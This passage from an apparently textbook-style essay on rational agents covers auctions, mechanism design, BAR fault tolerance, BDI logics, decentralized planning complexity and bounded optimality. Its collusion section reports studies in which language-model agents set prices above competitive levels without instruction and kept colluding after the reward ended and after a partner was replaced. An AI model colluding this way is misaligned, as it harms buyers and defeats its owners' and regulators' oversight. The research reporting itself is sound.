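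| 5 | Wins | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | Loses to the machine with a cost of 6 | 0 | 0 |

No bid earns more than the truthful one. Bidding 3 is also risky, because if a rival bid 3.50, the machine would win a job that costs it 4 and receive only 3.50. The losers cannot gain by lying either. If the machine with a cost of 6 bid 3, it would win, receive 4 and lose 2.

The argument works for any numbers. Let *c* be a machine's cost and *p* the lowest bid among its rivals. The machine wins if it bids less than *p*, and its profit is then *p* − *c*. Winning is therefore profitable when *c* is less than *p* and unprofitable when *c* is greater. If the machine bids *c*, it wins only when winning is profitable, whatever *p* is, so the agent doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids. Economists call a mechanism with this property strategyproof.

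The buyer pays 6 for a job that costs 4 to do. This premium shrinks as competition grows. For example, a fourth machine with a cost of 5 would lower the price to 5.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the rule to buying several things at once. The buyer chooses the cheapest plan, then pays each participant what the cheapest plan without that participant would have cost, minus what the others cost in the chosen plan. With a single job, the winner receives 6 − 0 = 6, as before.

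### A hidden letter

Agents can also trade work instead of money, and an agent may then lie about how much work it has. In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, two postal agents start from a post office on a circular road, which I will assume is eight miles long.

The first agent has letters for addresses one mile east and three miles west of the post office. The second has a letter for the far side of the circle, four miles away. Working alone, each would walk eight miles, but one agent could deliver all the letters in the same eight miles. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each expects to walk four miles.

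Now suppose the first agent hides the letter for the nearby address. It appears to have a six-mile trip, so it cannot reasonably agree to walk eight. The only deal left is for the second agent to deliver all the declared letters, which is no worse for the second agent than working alone. The first agent then secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks two miles instead of an expected four.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove the incentive to hide letters by using a weighted lottery to choose one agent to deliver everything. The weights maximise the product of the two agents' expected savings, so an agent that declares less work has a smaller chance of doing the whole round. The agent that hides its letter has a 3 in 8 chance of walking the full eight-mile circle and a 5 in 8 chance of walking two miles to deliver the hidden letter. On average it walks 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles, slightly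 more than if it had been honest.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under such lotteries no agent can gain by lying in "concave" domains, where adding a task to a longer list never adds more work than adding it to part of that list. Sending faxes is an example if the only work counted is connecting to each number. Postal rounds are not always concave, and an agent can sometimes gain by claiming to have a letter that does not exist and writing it if it has to hand it over. A designer therefore has to know what kind of work the agents will trade before relying on the rules to prevent lying.

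### When the bidders also run the auction

Vickrey's auction needs someone trustworthy to collect the bids and pay the winner. Shneidman and Parkes consider networks in which the participants have to do this themselves. Their main example is routing among the networks that make up the Internet. Each network states what it costs to carry a packet for others, and traffic takes the cheapest path.

In their example, the cheapest path from X to Z runs through D and C, which each cost 1. The alternative, through A, costs 5. If networks received whatever cost they stated, C might claim a cost of 5. Traffic from X to Z would then move to the path through A, which really costs 5 instead of 2, and C could still gain by earning more on other traffic. Under the VCG rule, C receives 5 − 1 = 4, because the best path without it costs 5 and D costs 1. It receives 4 whether it states a cost of 1 or 3, so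 it has no reason to lie.

But C also forwards other networks' messages and calculates what it owes them. It could state its cost truthfully and still alter a message or understate its bill. Shneidman and Parkes therefore require three properties:

- **Incentive compatibility:** a node cannot gain by misreporting its private information.
- **Communication compatibility:** a node cannot gain by dropping or changing messages it should pass on.
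- **Algorithm compatibility:** a node cannot gain by doing its share of the calculation wrongly.

If all three hold, rational nodes will carry out the algorithm as written, and Shneidman and Parkes call the implementation faithful. The guarantee is weaker than in Vickrey's auction, where truthful bidding is best whatever the others do, because following the algorithm is best only if the other nodes follow it too.

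To achieve this for routing, they make every neighbour of a node its checker. The node sends its checkers copies of the messages it receives, and they repeat its calculations. A node that alters a message cannot fool all its checkers, because the neighbour that sent the message still has the original. The checkers gain nothing by covering for the node. A trusted "bank" then compares their results. If the results differ while the nodes are still working out routes and prices, the bank makes them start that phase again, so no node can begin earning. Once traffic is flowing, the bank fines a cheating node slightly more than the node stood to gain.

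The result is a mathematical proof that assumes the network does not change and nodes do not collude. It comes with no measurements of a running system. Shneidman and Parkes warn that the scheme might treat an ordinary crash as manipulation and punish it. A broken node that kept making arithmetic errors could also force the bank to restart the same phase forever.

### A backup service for selfish computers

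Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, set out to handle broken and selfish nodes together. Their BAR model has three kinds of node:

- **Byzantine** nodes may deviate in any way, for any reason.
- **Altruistic** nodes follow the protocol even when deviating would pay.
- **Rational** nodes deviate only if doing so increases their net benefit.

The protocols need no altruistic nodes. They still work when slightly under a third of the nodes are Byzantine and all the rest are rational.

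Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build BAR-B, a service in which members store backups on one another's computers. They intended it for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, where a trusted authority decides who may join. That condition matters because a member who could return under a new name would have little to fear from expulsion.

The design has three levels. At the bottom, a group of nodes keeps identical copies of a shared record and agrees on every change, so together they behave like one honest computer. The middle level assigns work to particular nodes and records whether they did it. The top level handles the backups.

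Most of the ingenuity is in removing small reasons to cheat at the bottom level. A rational node has no reason to pass on another node's request, so the nodes take turns proposing changes. A node might pretend that a proposal never arrived so that it can send a short "timed out" message instead of a long one, so the designers made the timeout message as long as the longest proposal. Nodes that send timeout messages too early or too late must do extra work, called penance, before the others will deal with them again.

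Tolerating *f* Byzantine nodes normally takes at least 3*f* + 1 nodes, but this protocol needs 3*f* + 2. If the node whose turn it is to propose responds slowly, the others want to finish the round so that their own turns come sooner. The slow node wants its proposal to go through and might obstruct them. The protocol therefore doesn't let the slow node take part in finishing the round, so it needs one extra node.

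At the top level, a node that accepts a piece of someone's backup signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and the node's signed reply prove that it cheated, and the others expel it. A failure to reply is harder to prove, since the node could claim it never received the request. So if a direct request gets no answer, the owner sends it again through the shared record, where every member can see whether the node replies.

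In tests with 11 nodes, BAR-B stored 100 MB in 219 seconds and retrieved it in 90. The data could have survived three node failures. After a disk failure, recovery took just under six minutes. The shared record handled about 15 requests a second. An agreement took up to 175 milliseconds with 23 nodes, whereas PBFT, an established protocol that tolerates only Byzantine faults, took 15 milliseconds on slower hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the digital signatures their protocol requires. These speeds are acceptable for overnight backups but would be poor for a busy trading system.

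The measurements show how much overhead the protection adds, but not how well it works against real selfish users. Aiyer and colleagues rely on proofs to show that it works, and these assume that members value the service far more than the resources it takes from them and will not risk losing it to save a little bandwidth.

### Preferences the designer did not expect

A buyer using Vickrey's auction must know that the bidders want profit, but does not need to know their costs. Some companies, however, will accept a short-term loss to drive out a competitor, as Shneidman and Parkes acknowledge. The machine with a cost of 6 could bid 4.01, knowing that it would probably lose. The winner would then receive 4.01 instead of 6, and its profit would fall from 2 to 0.01. The attack costs the bidder nothing unless it wins. The BAR model covers such cases by counting any node with unknown motives as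 Byzantine, which works only while such nodes are few.

The problem is worse if an agent has no settled preferences. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the wording of the prompt. If an agent estimates the cost of a job as 4 under one wording and 7 under another, it has no single true cost to bid. An owner can avoid this by calculating the cost in ordinary code and giving the agent the number.

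### Collusion

Vickrey's rule protects the buyer against bidders acting alone but not against bidders who collude. If the machines with costs of 4 and 6 belong to friends, the second can bid 8.99 instead of 6. The first still wins but receives 8.99, and the friends can share the extra 2.99. BAR protocols treat colluders as Byzantine, so their guarantees fail if colluders and broken nodes together exceed the number of Byzantine nodes the protocol tolerates.

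Software may also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between its owners. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that agents built on the language model GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. In simulated auctions, sellers colluded much more when they could message one another, and less under regulatory oversight. High prices alone do not show how firmly a group is colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that a cartel needs members to punish anyone who undercuts it, so an investigator has to find out how the others would respond to a price cut.

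Designers can limit messages between bidders, but replacing a colluding agent may not end the collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward kept colluding after the reward stopped, even when told it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent still colluded. A full wipe of the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often did not.

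### The cost of truthful rules

Choosing the winner for one job is trivial, but the VCG mechanism has to find the cheapest plan for all the jobs together, then repeat the search with each participant left out in turn. For the parcel router's thousand parcels, even the first search may take too long. Using a quick approximation instead can remove the participants' reason to bid truthfully.

Suppose machine P can do either of two jobs for 5, or both for 6 because it has to set up only once. Machine Q can do the first for 4 and the second for 7. The cheapest plan gives both jobs to P. A buyer without time to search for that plan instead gives each job to its lowest bidder, so Q gets the first and P the second, at a total cost of 9. Without P, the jobs would cost 11, so the VCG formula pays P 11 minus Q's 4, which is 7, for a profit of 2. If P falsely bids 3 for the first job, it wins both, receives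 11 and makes a profit of 5. The lie happens to produce the cheapest plan, but bidders now have to anticipate both their rivals' bids and the behavior of the buyer's algorithm.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying what they sell. If doing one job does not affect the cost of another, a separate second-price auction for each job is truthful and needs almost no calculation. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists simple mechanisms and the price of truthfulness among the main topics of the past two decades.

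Payments can also be expensive. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a voting procedure, the Clarke tax, in which honesty is in an agent's interest only if the tax money leaves the system. The agents lose that money in exchange for stability.

### Bidders that make mistakes

Even when honesty is the best strategy, participants may not realise it. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested language models in such auctions, with three bidders and items worth up to 49 dollars to each. The models bid less than the items were worth to them, by an average of 0.5 dollars for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.3 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Gemma 3.

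The models' bids were closer to their true values in an ascending auction, where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The outcome for truthful bidders is the same, but it is easier to see that they should stay until the price reaches their value. The average shortfalls dropped to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars, and Gemma's fell from 5.3 to 0.3. Setting out the possible payoffs in the prompt roughly halved the errors, whereas prompts to think about the other bidders' beliefs made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose models that made enough mistakes to study. More capable models already bid almost truthfully, so these errors mainly concern owners who use cheap models.

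Agents can make bidding errors that don't change who wins. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small models from Meta. The bidder that valued the item most won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its value of 90 in all 30 auctions, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did so only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

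### Bargaining between language models

Bargaining is harder than bidding, because the best strategy depends on what the other side does. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two goods that they valued differently. In the basic version, the best result was to give each agent all of the good it preferred, which was worth 400 in total. Splitting both goods evenly was worth 300, or 75% of the best result. The table gives the average share of the best result that the agents achieved, counting failed negotiations as zero.

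| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 68% | 71% |
| Fixed message formats and turns | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed formats, with software checking each message | 78% | 83% |

With fixed formats, every negotiation ended in agreement, up from 90% and 93% in free conversation. Part of that increase reflects a measurement error, because Albayaydh and Zhao found that their software had missed two agreements in the smaller model's conversations. Checking messages made the results more consistent but barely changed the average. Even with all this help, the smaller model did little better than an even split.

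*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models bargaining over supply contracts with ideal rational agents. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases, against 100% for the ideal agents, and their deals captured 95.4% of the possible value. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for the ideal agents. Once the researchers counted losses from delay, the models kept only 66.2% of the value, against 96.4% for the ideal agents. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in larger markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, they replaced the people in classic trading experiments with language models. Prices settled more slowly or not at all, and the models allocated goods less efficiently than people had.

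A high agreement rate can be a bad sign, because sometimes the right outcome is no deal. If a seller's cost is 6 and the buyer values the job at 5, any price makes at least one of them worse off. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that leading models accepted deals that lost them money and failed to walk away when no worthwhile trade existed. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, therefore scores both how often an agent reaches a deal and whether it recognises when no worthwhile deal exists.

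An owner can prevent the losing deals with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any price below cost before the agent's acceptance goes out. The code needs only the owner's cost, which the owner knows. It will not help an agent find a good deal it has overlooked, or reach one before delay has used up most of the value.

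## Is rationality too ideal a standard for real programs?

No working program is fully rational. A program assigning a thousand parcels has too many possible assignments to compare, and no computer can run the belief-desire-intention loop as Rao and Georgeff first wrote it. But critics who call the standard too ideal are making several different complaints, and answering one seldom answers the others.

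Whether rationality is too ideal a standard also depends on how an engineer uses it. As a mechanism, it means that the program itself works out the best action while it runs. As a specification, it is the designers' statement of how the program should behave, whatever code produces that behaviour. As a measure, it is a score for ranking programs. An objection that rules out rationality as a mechanism may not rule it out as a measure.

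### Believing everything that follows

Most formal theories of agents define belief in terms of possible worlds, where a world is one complete way that things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the rest. Suppose the router's only information is that parcel 17 left Leeds this morning. The parcel is on the motorway in some of the remaining worlds and in a depot in York in others, so the router believes that the parcel has left Leeds but not that it is on the motorway.

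Rao and Georgeff treat desires and intentions in the same way, with one set of worlds that the agent would like and another that it intends. Researchers call theories of this kind BDI logics. A well-known example is LORA, the Logic of Rational Agents, which Wooldridge presented in the 2000 book *Reasoning about Rational Agents*. LORA adds operators for belief, desire and intention to a logic of actions and time, with a fixed past and a branching future.

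Two rules hold for belief in these logics:

- **Necessitation:** if a statement is provable, the agent believes it. A provable statement is true in every world, so it is true in all the worlds that the agent has left.
- **Distribution (axiom K):** if the agent believes "if p, then q" and also believes p, it believes q.

Together they have a drastic result. Suppose that q follows logically from p, so that "if p, then q" is provable:

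```
1.  if p, then q                          (provable)
2.  Bel(if p, then q)                     (from 1, by necessitation)
3.  if Bel(p), then Bel(q)                (from 2, by distribution)
```

Since this works for any p and q, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logicians call this property logical omniscience.

Suppose the router stores the number 8,051. The prime factors of 8,051 are provably 83 and 97, so in the logic the router believes this, even if none of its code can divide. A short program could find these factors, but the same derivation applies to a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Many websites publish such numbers as encryption keys because nobody knows how to recover the primes in any useful time. In the logic, an agent believes the correct factors as soon as it has read the number.

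Rao and Georgeff's rules for belief, a standard set called KD45, also require that an agent never believes a contradiction and is always right about what it does and does not believe. But real databases can contain contradictions. If one table puts parcel 17 in bay 4 and another puts it in bay 9, no possible world fits both records.

Rao and Georgeff keep necessitation and distribution for desires and intentions, and again require consistency. The router must then intend that 83 times 97 equal 8,051, which is silly but harmless. The consistency rule causes more trouble, because they write in the same paper that desires may be incompatible. In their logic, an airport cannot desire that one aircraft land on a runway and also desire that another land there at the same moment.

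Some of their systems do avoid one unwelcome consequence. Suppose the router intends to send a parcel with carrier B and believes that this will annoy carrier A. It should not therefore intend to annoy A, or it might keep trying if A took the news calmly. In these systems, the worlds an agent intends overlap with the worlds it believes possible without matching them exactly. A can then be annoyed in every world the router believes possible but not in every world it intends. The router therefore need not intend side effects that it merely believes will happen, but it must still intend the logical consequences of its intentions, because a logical implication holds in every world.

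### What a specification can ask for

Wooldridge acknowledges that real agents do not reason like this. Allen (2001), in a review also titled *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, quotes his statement that the book's accounts of mental states "represent idealizations of true states of affairs". Allen adds that Wooldridge offers LORA as a specification of how rational agents ought to behave but does not show how to construct them. On that reading, a program does not have to derive all the consequences of its beliefs. The designer derives the ones that matter and checks that the program acts accordingly.

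This reply works when the relevant consequences are easy to find. If the router believes that parcel 17 is in Leeds and that the Leeds depot is shut, a specification can reasonably treat it as believing that parcel 17 is in a shut depot. The reply works badly when the consequences are hard to find. Suppose the specification requires the router to book three vans whenever it believes that the day's parcels fit into three. The router stores the size of every parcel and every van, so in the logic it believes that the parcels fit whenever they do. But no known method solves every packing problem quickly, so no known program meets the specification every day.

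Omniscience can also make a good system fail its specification. A carrier might want to prove that a rival who intercepts its encrypted price cannot know the price. In the logic, the rival does know it, because the public key and the encrypted message together determine the price. Every public-key encryption scheme would therefore fail, including those that protect prices well in practice.

Allen objects that Wooldridge's agents hold their beliefs as separate, explicit items, so an agent that believed every consequence of its beliefs would need infinitely many of them. Such an agent is hard to reconcile with Wooldridge's stated aim of modelling agents with limited capacities.

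The other reply is to weaken the logic. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four ways to do this. The table shows how each would treat the 617-digit number.

| Approach | What the agent believes | Does it believe the right factors? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The statements on an explicit list | Only if they are on the list |
| Awareness | What is true in all its remaining worlds, if it is also aware of the statement | Only if the factors have come to its attention |
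| Algorithmic knowledge | What its own procedure can confirm | Only if its procedure can check them |
| Impossible worlds | What is true in all its remaining worlds, some of which may break the laws of logic | Not while it has a world left in which the factors are different |

Halpern and Pucella found that these approaches can describe exactly the same states of belief in some settings but differ in others, especially when probabilities are involved. Algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice for the carrier's encrypted price, because the carrier's security depends on what the rival's computers can work out.

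Philosophers are less satisfied. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) argues that both replies by Jaakko Hintikka, a pioneer of the logic of knowledge, fail. Jago finds that a third reply, by Max Cresswell, can be repaired, but only by treating knowledge as a relation to sentences, an approach that defenders of possible worlds have often criticised.

Programmers had already settled for the syntactic approach, which treats an agent's beliefs as a list of sentences. The working version of Rao and Georgeff's interpreter, for example, stores a list of plain facts and derives nothing from them except through plans. As a result, an engineer who knows two of the program's beliefs can't assume that it has drawn the conclusions that follow from combining them. An agent that believes only what is on its list is easy to build, but Newell's method of predicting behaviour from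 knowledge needs an agent that uses what it knows.

Omniscience therefore makes a BDI logic unusable as a mechanism and awkward as a specification. Rationality still works as a measure, because a score such as the number of parcels delivered on time depends on what the program does, so the programmer need not decide what the program believes.

### Which states of a program are beliefs?

Suppose an engineer uses the logic as a specification and wants to check the router against it. The logic defines a belief by a set of worlds, but the router contains only a database, some threads and a few thousand variables. Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe such definitions as ungrounded. The engineer has no clear way to derive a program from the specification, and no general way to determine what a finished program believes, desires or intends.

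Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, argues that a theory of agents should be taken seriously only if it is computationally grounded, meaning that it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. Otherwise, Wooldridge argues, researchers cannot claim that their theories express properties of real multi-agent systems.

Belief and knowledge can meet the condition through interpreted systems, the model behind the work on network protocols that Shoham admired. Each agent has a local state, which is everything it has stored. A global state combines all the local states with the state of the environment. The possible worlds are the global states that the system can reach, and an agent cannot rule out those in which its local state is the same as now. It knows a statement if the statement is true in all the worlds it cannot rule out.

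The router's local state is a single word, "open" or "shut", and B's depot is itself either open or shut, so there are four global states. Which of them can occur depends on how B's program announces a closure. In one design, it sends a notice after the depot shuts, and the notice may be late or get lost. In the other, it sends the notice first and keeps the depot open until the router has acknowledged it. In both designs, a depot that shuts stays shut for the day.

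| Depot | Router's record | Notice after closing | Notice before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "open" | Can occur | Can occur |
| Open | "shut" | Cannot occur | Can occur |
| Shut | "open" | Can occur | Cannot occur |
| Shut | "shut" | Can occur | Can occur |

If B sends the notice after closing, a router that has recorded "shut" knows that the depot is shut. A router that has recorded "open" doesn't know whether the depot is open, because the notice may have been lost. If B instead sends the notice first and waits for an acknowledgement before closing, a record of "open" guarantees that the depot is open, but the router may record "shut" a few minutes before the depot closes. An engineer who wants the router never to send parcels to a closed depot should choose this second design. It works only for planned closures, because a flood can close the depot before the router acknowledges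 the notice.

The definition lets engineers settle an argument about mental states by counting rows in a table, which is the kind of test they need. It also shows that what a program knows depends on the rest of the system, because the same stored word counts as knowledge in one design but not in the other.

Grounded knowledge is still omniscient. The router counts as knowing the factors of 8,051, because they are the same in every reachable state. This is less of a problem here, because the engineer uses "knows" to describe what the router's state guarantees, not what the router has worked out. Knowledge also cannot be false, but the router's estimates sometimes are. To allow for false estimates, a designer can define belief by counting only the states that occur when everything works as assumed, for example when no notice gets lost. The router then has a false belief whenever an assumption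 fails.

Desires and intentions are harder to ground. A list of reachable states includes some in which parcels arrive and some in which they go missing, but it doesn't mark which of these the router is meant to bring about. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who took an early grounded approach they called situated automata, handled an agent's perception and action differently. For perception, one of their programs converted a description of what the agent should know into a simple machine, and the possible worlds in the description were the machine's own states. For action, another program turned rules for reducing goals to simpler goals into a table of what to do in each situation. The finished agent looks up its actions in this table and does no reasoning about goals.

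PRS and Jason define an intention as a stack of plans. This definition is precise, but an agent gets no early warning when two intentions conflict, as with the two parcels that need the last place on the six o'clock van. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis, instead defines an agent's behaviour by constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of its plans. An agent can then revise its intentions to keep them consistent with its beliefs and with each other, while taking account of which are better. Under this definition, the intentions for the two parcels conflict as soon as the router has both, because the parcels can't both get the place in any possible future.

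However, examining possible futures takes time. Two intentions with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third raises the number to more than five trillion. An interpreter therefore has to find conflicts without checking every interleaving.

### The best joint plan

Even an agent with clear beliefs and goals may be unable to work out the best choice. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) measured how much harder the problem becomes when several agents have to choose together. Their agents share one goal, like two robots pushing a box. Each robot has its own sensors, and communicating takes time they could spend pushing. A planner has to decide in advance what each robot should do after every series of readings it might get.

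Researchers had already classified the simpler versions of the problem, in which one agent maximises its total expected reward over a limited number of steps.

| Who decides, and what they can observe | Class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | A computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the problem |
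| One agent that sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time method exists |
| Two or more agents, each seeing a different part | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time method exists |

Bernstein and colleagues proved the result in the last row. The word "certainly" is justified there because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, whereas most claims that a problem is hard depend on an unproved assumption, such as that P and NP differ. Bernstein and colleagues add that any method will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

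For example, suppose each of two robots has a sensor with two possible readings and chooses between two actions after each reading. Over three steps, a robot might see 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different series of readings. A plan must name an action for each series, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, plans for one robot and about 268 million pairs of plans. Over five steps, there are 62 series and about 2 × 10^37 pairs of plans.

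A problem with many candidates can still be easy, because a clever method may avoid checking most of them. The proof shows that no method can avoid enough of the work in every case to make the problem easy. It uses a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether square tiles of several types can cover a large grid, given rules for which types may sit beside or below one another.

Bernstein and colleagues turn this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square without consulting the other. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the top corner.

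A single agent that saw both squares could cheat by naming any two tiles that matched. Two agents that cannot confer must give answers that fit together whichever squares come up, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have already agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid. The grid can be enormous even when the task's description is short, because 40 coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of more than a million. A planner that could always find the best joint plan quickly could therefore also solve huge tiling puzzles quickly, which mathematicians know is impossible.

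The problem is harder for agents that run indefinitely, as most of the programs in question do. Under several common definitions of the best plan, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case, even for a single agent that sees only part of the state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 survey of such results, attributes the jump in complexity between one agent and two to the lack of a common belief state, a single summary of the evidence that every agent shares. It therefore treats the jump as a formal argument for designs in which agents create common knowledge by communicating. If a channel makes every observation public, the agents can plan as one and avoid the jump, though their problem is still PSPACE-complete.

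However, sending messages usually takes time or other resources. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The two findings are compatible if sending messages takes resources, because the agents then have to work out when a message is worth sending as well as what to do.

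Goldman and Zilberstein also showed that the difficulty depends heavily on how the agents affect one another. Planning for two robots that clean separate buildings is much easier than planning for two that push one box. Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problems that range in complexity from NEXP down to P, for example by assuming that one agent's actions do not influence what happens to another. They also gave two polynomial-time algorithms that find the best plan for useful classes of problems with a definite goal.

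When agents have different owners, even working out what rational agents would do can be difficult. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that a solution always exists but researchers don't expect a fast general method for finding it. Finding a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted party recommends a move to each player, takes only polynomial time. Designers who can choose the rules can do even better with Vickrey's auction, in which each agent's best bid does not depend on what the others do.

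These worst-case theorems show that some instances must be hard, but the ones a factory meets each day may not be. The theorems still rule out always choosing the best joint plan as a mechanism for general-purpose agents. Requiring it in a specification is no use either, because no feasible program can do it in every case. The theorems also weaken rationality as a measure, since nobody can score a program as a share of the best result without being able to compute that result.

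### Choosing the best program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed changing what the designer tries to optimise. In their terms, a perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real program can do because choosing takes time. They distinguish two weaker ideals. An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. For example, a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long is calculatively rational. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best amount and kind of thinking for each decision, but working that out also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

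Their alternative is bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. The definitions of perfect rationality and bounded optimality are almost the same:

- perfect rationality: f* = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)
- bounded optimality: l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, **E**)

Here "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The function *f* is any rule that assigns an action to every possible series of observations, whether or not a computer could follow it in time. M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and *l* is one of them. **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with its probability. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the agent runs, including any losses from the time it spends thinking.

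The designer now maximises over programs instead of actions, so at least one program is certain to meet the standard. Among all the chess programs that fit on a given computer, at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves but lose on time, which counts against it in V.

A program's limits can change which behaviour is rational, as well as how close the program gets to it. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two perfect reasoners who know how many rounds they will play betray each other throughout, because neither gains from cooperating in the last round, so neither gains from cooperating in the one before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite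 a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that simple machines can settle into near-complete cooperation if their memory is not too large for the number of rounds. A designer who tried to approximate the perfect reasoner would therefore be aiming at the worse result.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian worked out the theory for a simple kind of agent that has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality, and runs them one after another. When the deadline arrives, it acts on the best answer it has finished. In their example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds.

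| Program | How its value arises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The best procedure makes a poor program, because seven times in ten the deadline comes before it finishes. The last two programs tie for the best value. If the deadline were always at six seconds, the best program would simply run the best procedure that finishes in time.

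Russell and Subramanian applied this to a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and they jam if the next one arrives before the machine has dealt with the last. A real machine of this kind used one neural network. Russell and Subramanian simulated a choice of 40 networks, in which the slower ones read more accurately, and let the machine reject a letter at any time. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. A machine that has a quick answer ready and uses any spare time to improve it copes better with surprises than one that uses a single method.

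The strict definition is very sensitive to detail, because a slightly faster chip may change which program is best. They therefore also defined asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program *l* has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every environment of complexity n greater than n₀:

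V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here V* is the program's value in the least favourable environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. Roughly, the program's design is sound if it needs only a faster computer to match what any other program can do on the original one.

This looser standard lets a designer build an agent without knowing when deadlines will fall. The agent runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and acts on the best answer so far when time runs out. With the three procedures above, it would run the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has a first answer after half a second and the best answer after 2.75 seconds, whereas the optimal program on the original machine takes two seconds to produce its first answer and seven for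 a better one.

### Can a designer find the best program?

For the mail sorter, finding the best sequence of 40 networks with Russell and Subramanian's general method takes on the order of a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. But the method requires knowing the quality and running time of every network and the pattern of arrivals. It also assumes that each letter is a separate problem. That assumption fails for the parcel router, because giving B a parcel at noon can leave B's van full at one o'clock.

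A designer can learn some of this information from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are within 0.01, the resulting program will, with high probability, be within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best. This guarantee is good, but it applies only relative to other programs of the same simple form.

Searching all possible programs for the best one is infeasible. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the number of different programs that could fit in a computer's eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. They do not identify which of these plays the best chess, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for larger classes of agent. A small program that keeps learning may also have to keep rewriting itself, leaving no stable best version to find.

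Bounded optimality therefore moves the difficult calculation from the agent to its designer. This helps because a designer has months for it, while an air-traffic program has seconds. But moving it does not make the calculation possible, and usually nobody will know whether a program is bounded-optimal.

The quantity V is still useful because an engineer can run two programs on the same machine in the same range of situations and compare their scores. Schut and Wooldridge did this with bold, cautious and adaptive agents on their grid. The result depends on the situations chosen. A router that always books carrier A is bounded-optimal in a world where A is always the best choice, but an engineer who tests it only in such a world will not learn that it cannot cope with a flood. Anyone who claims that a program is rational in this sense should specify the machine, the environments and whose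 utilities were used.

### A theory apart from practice

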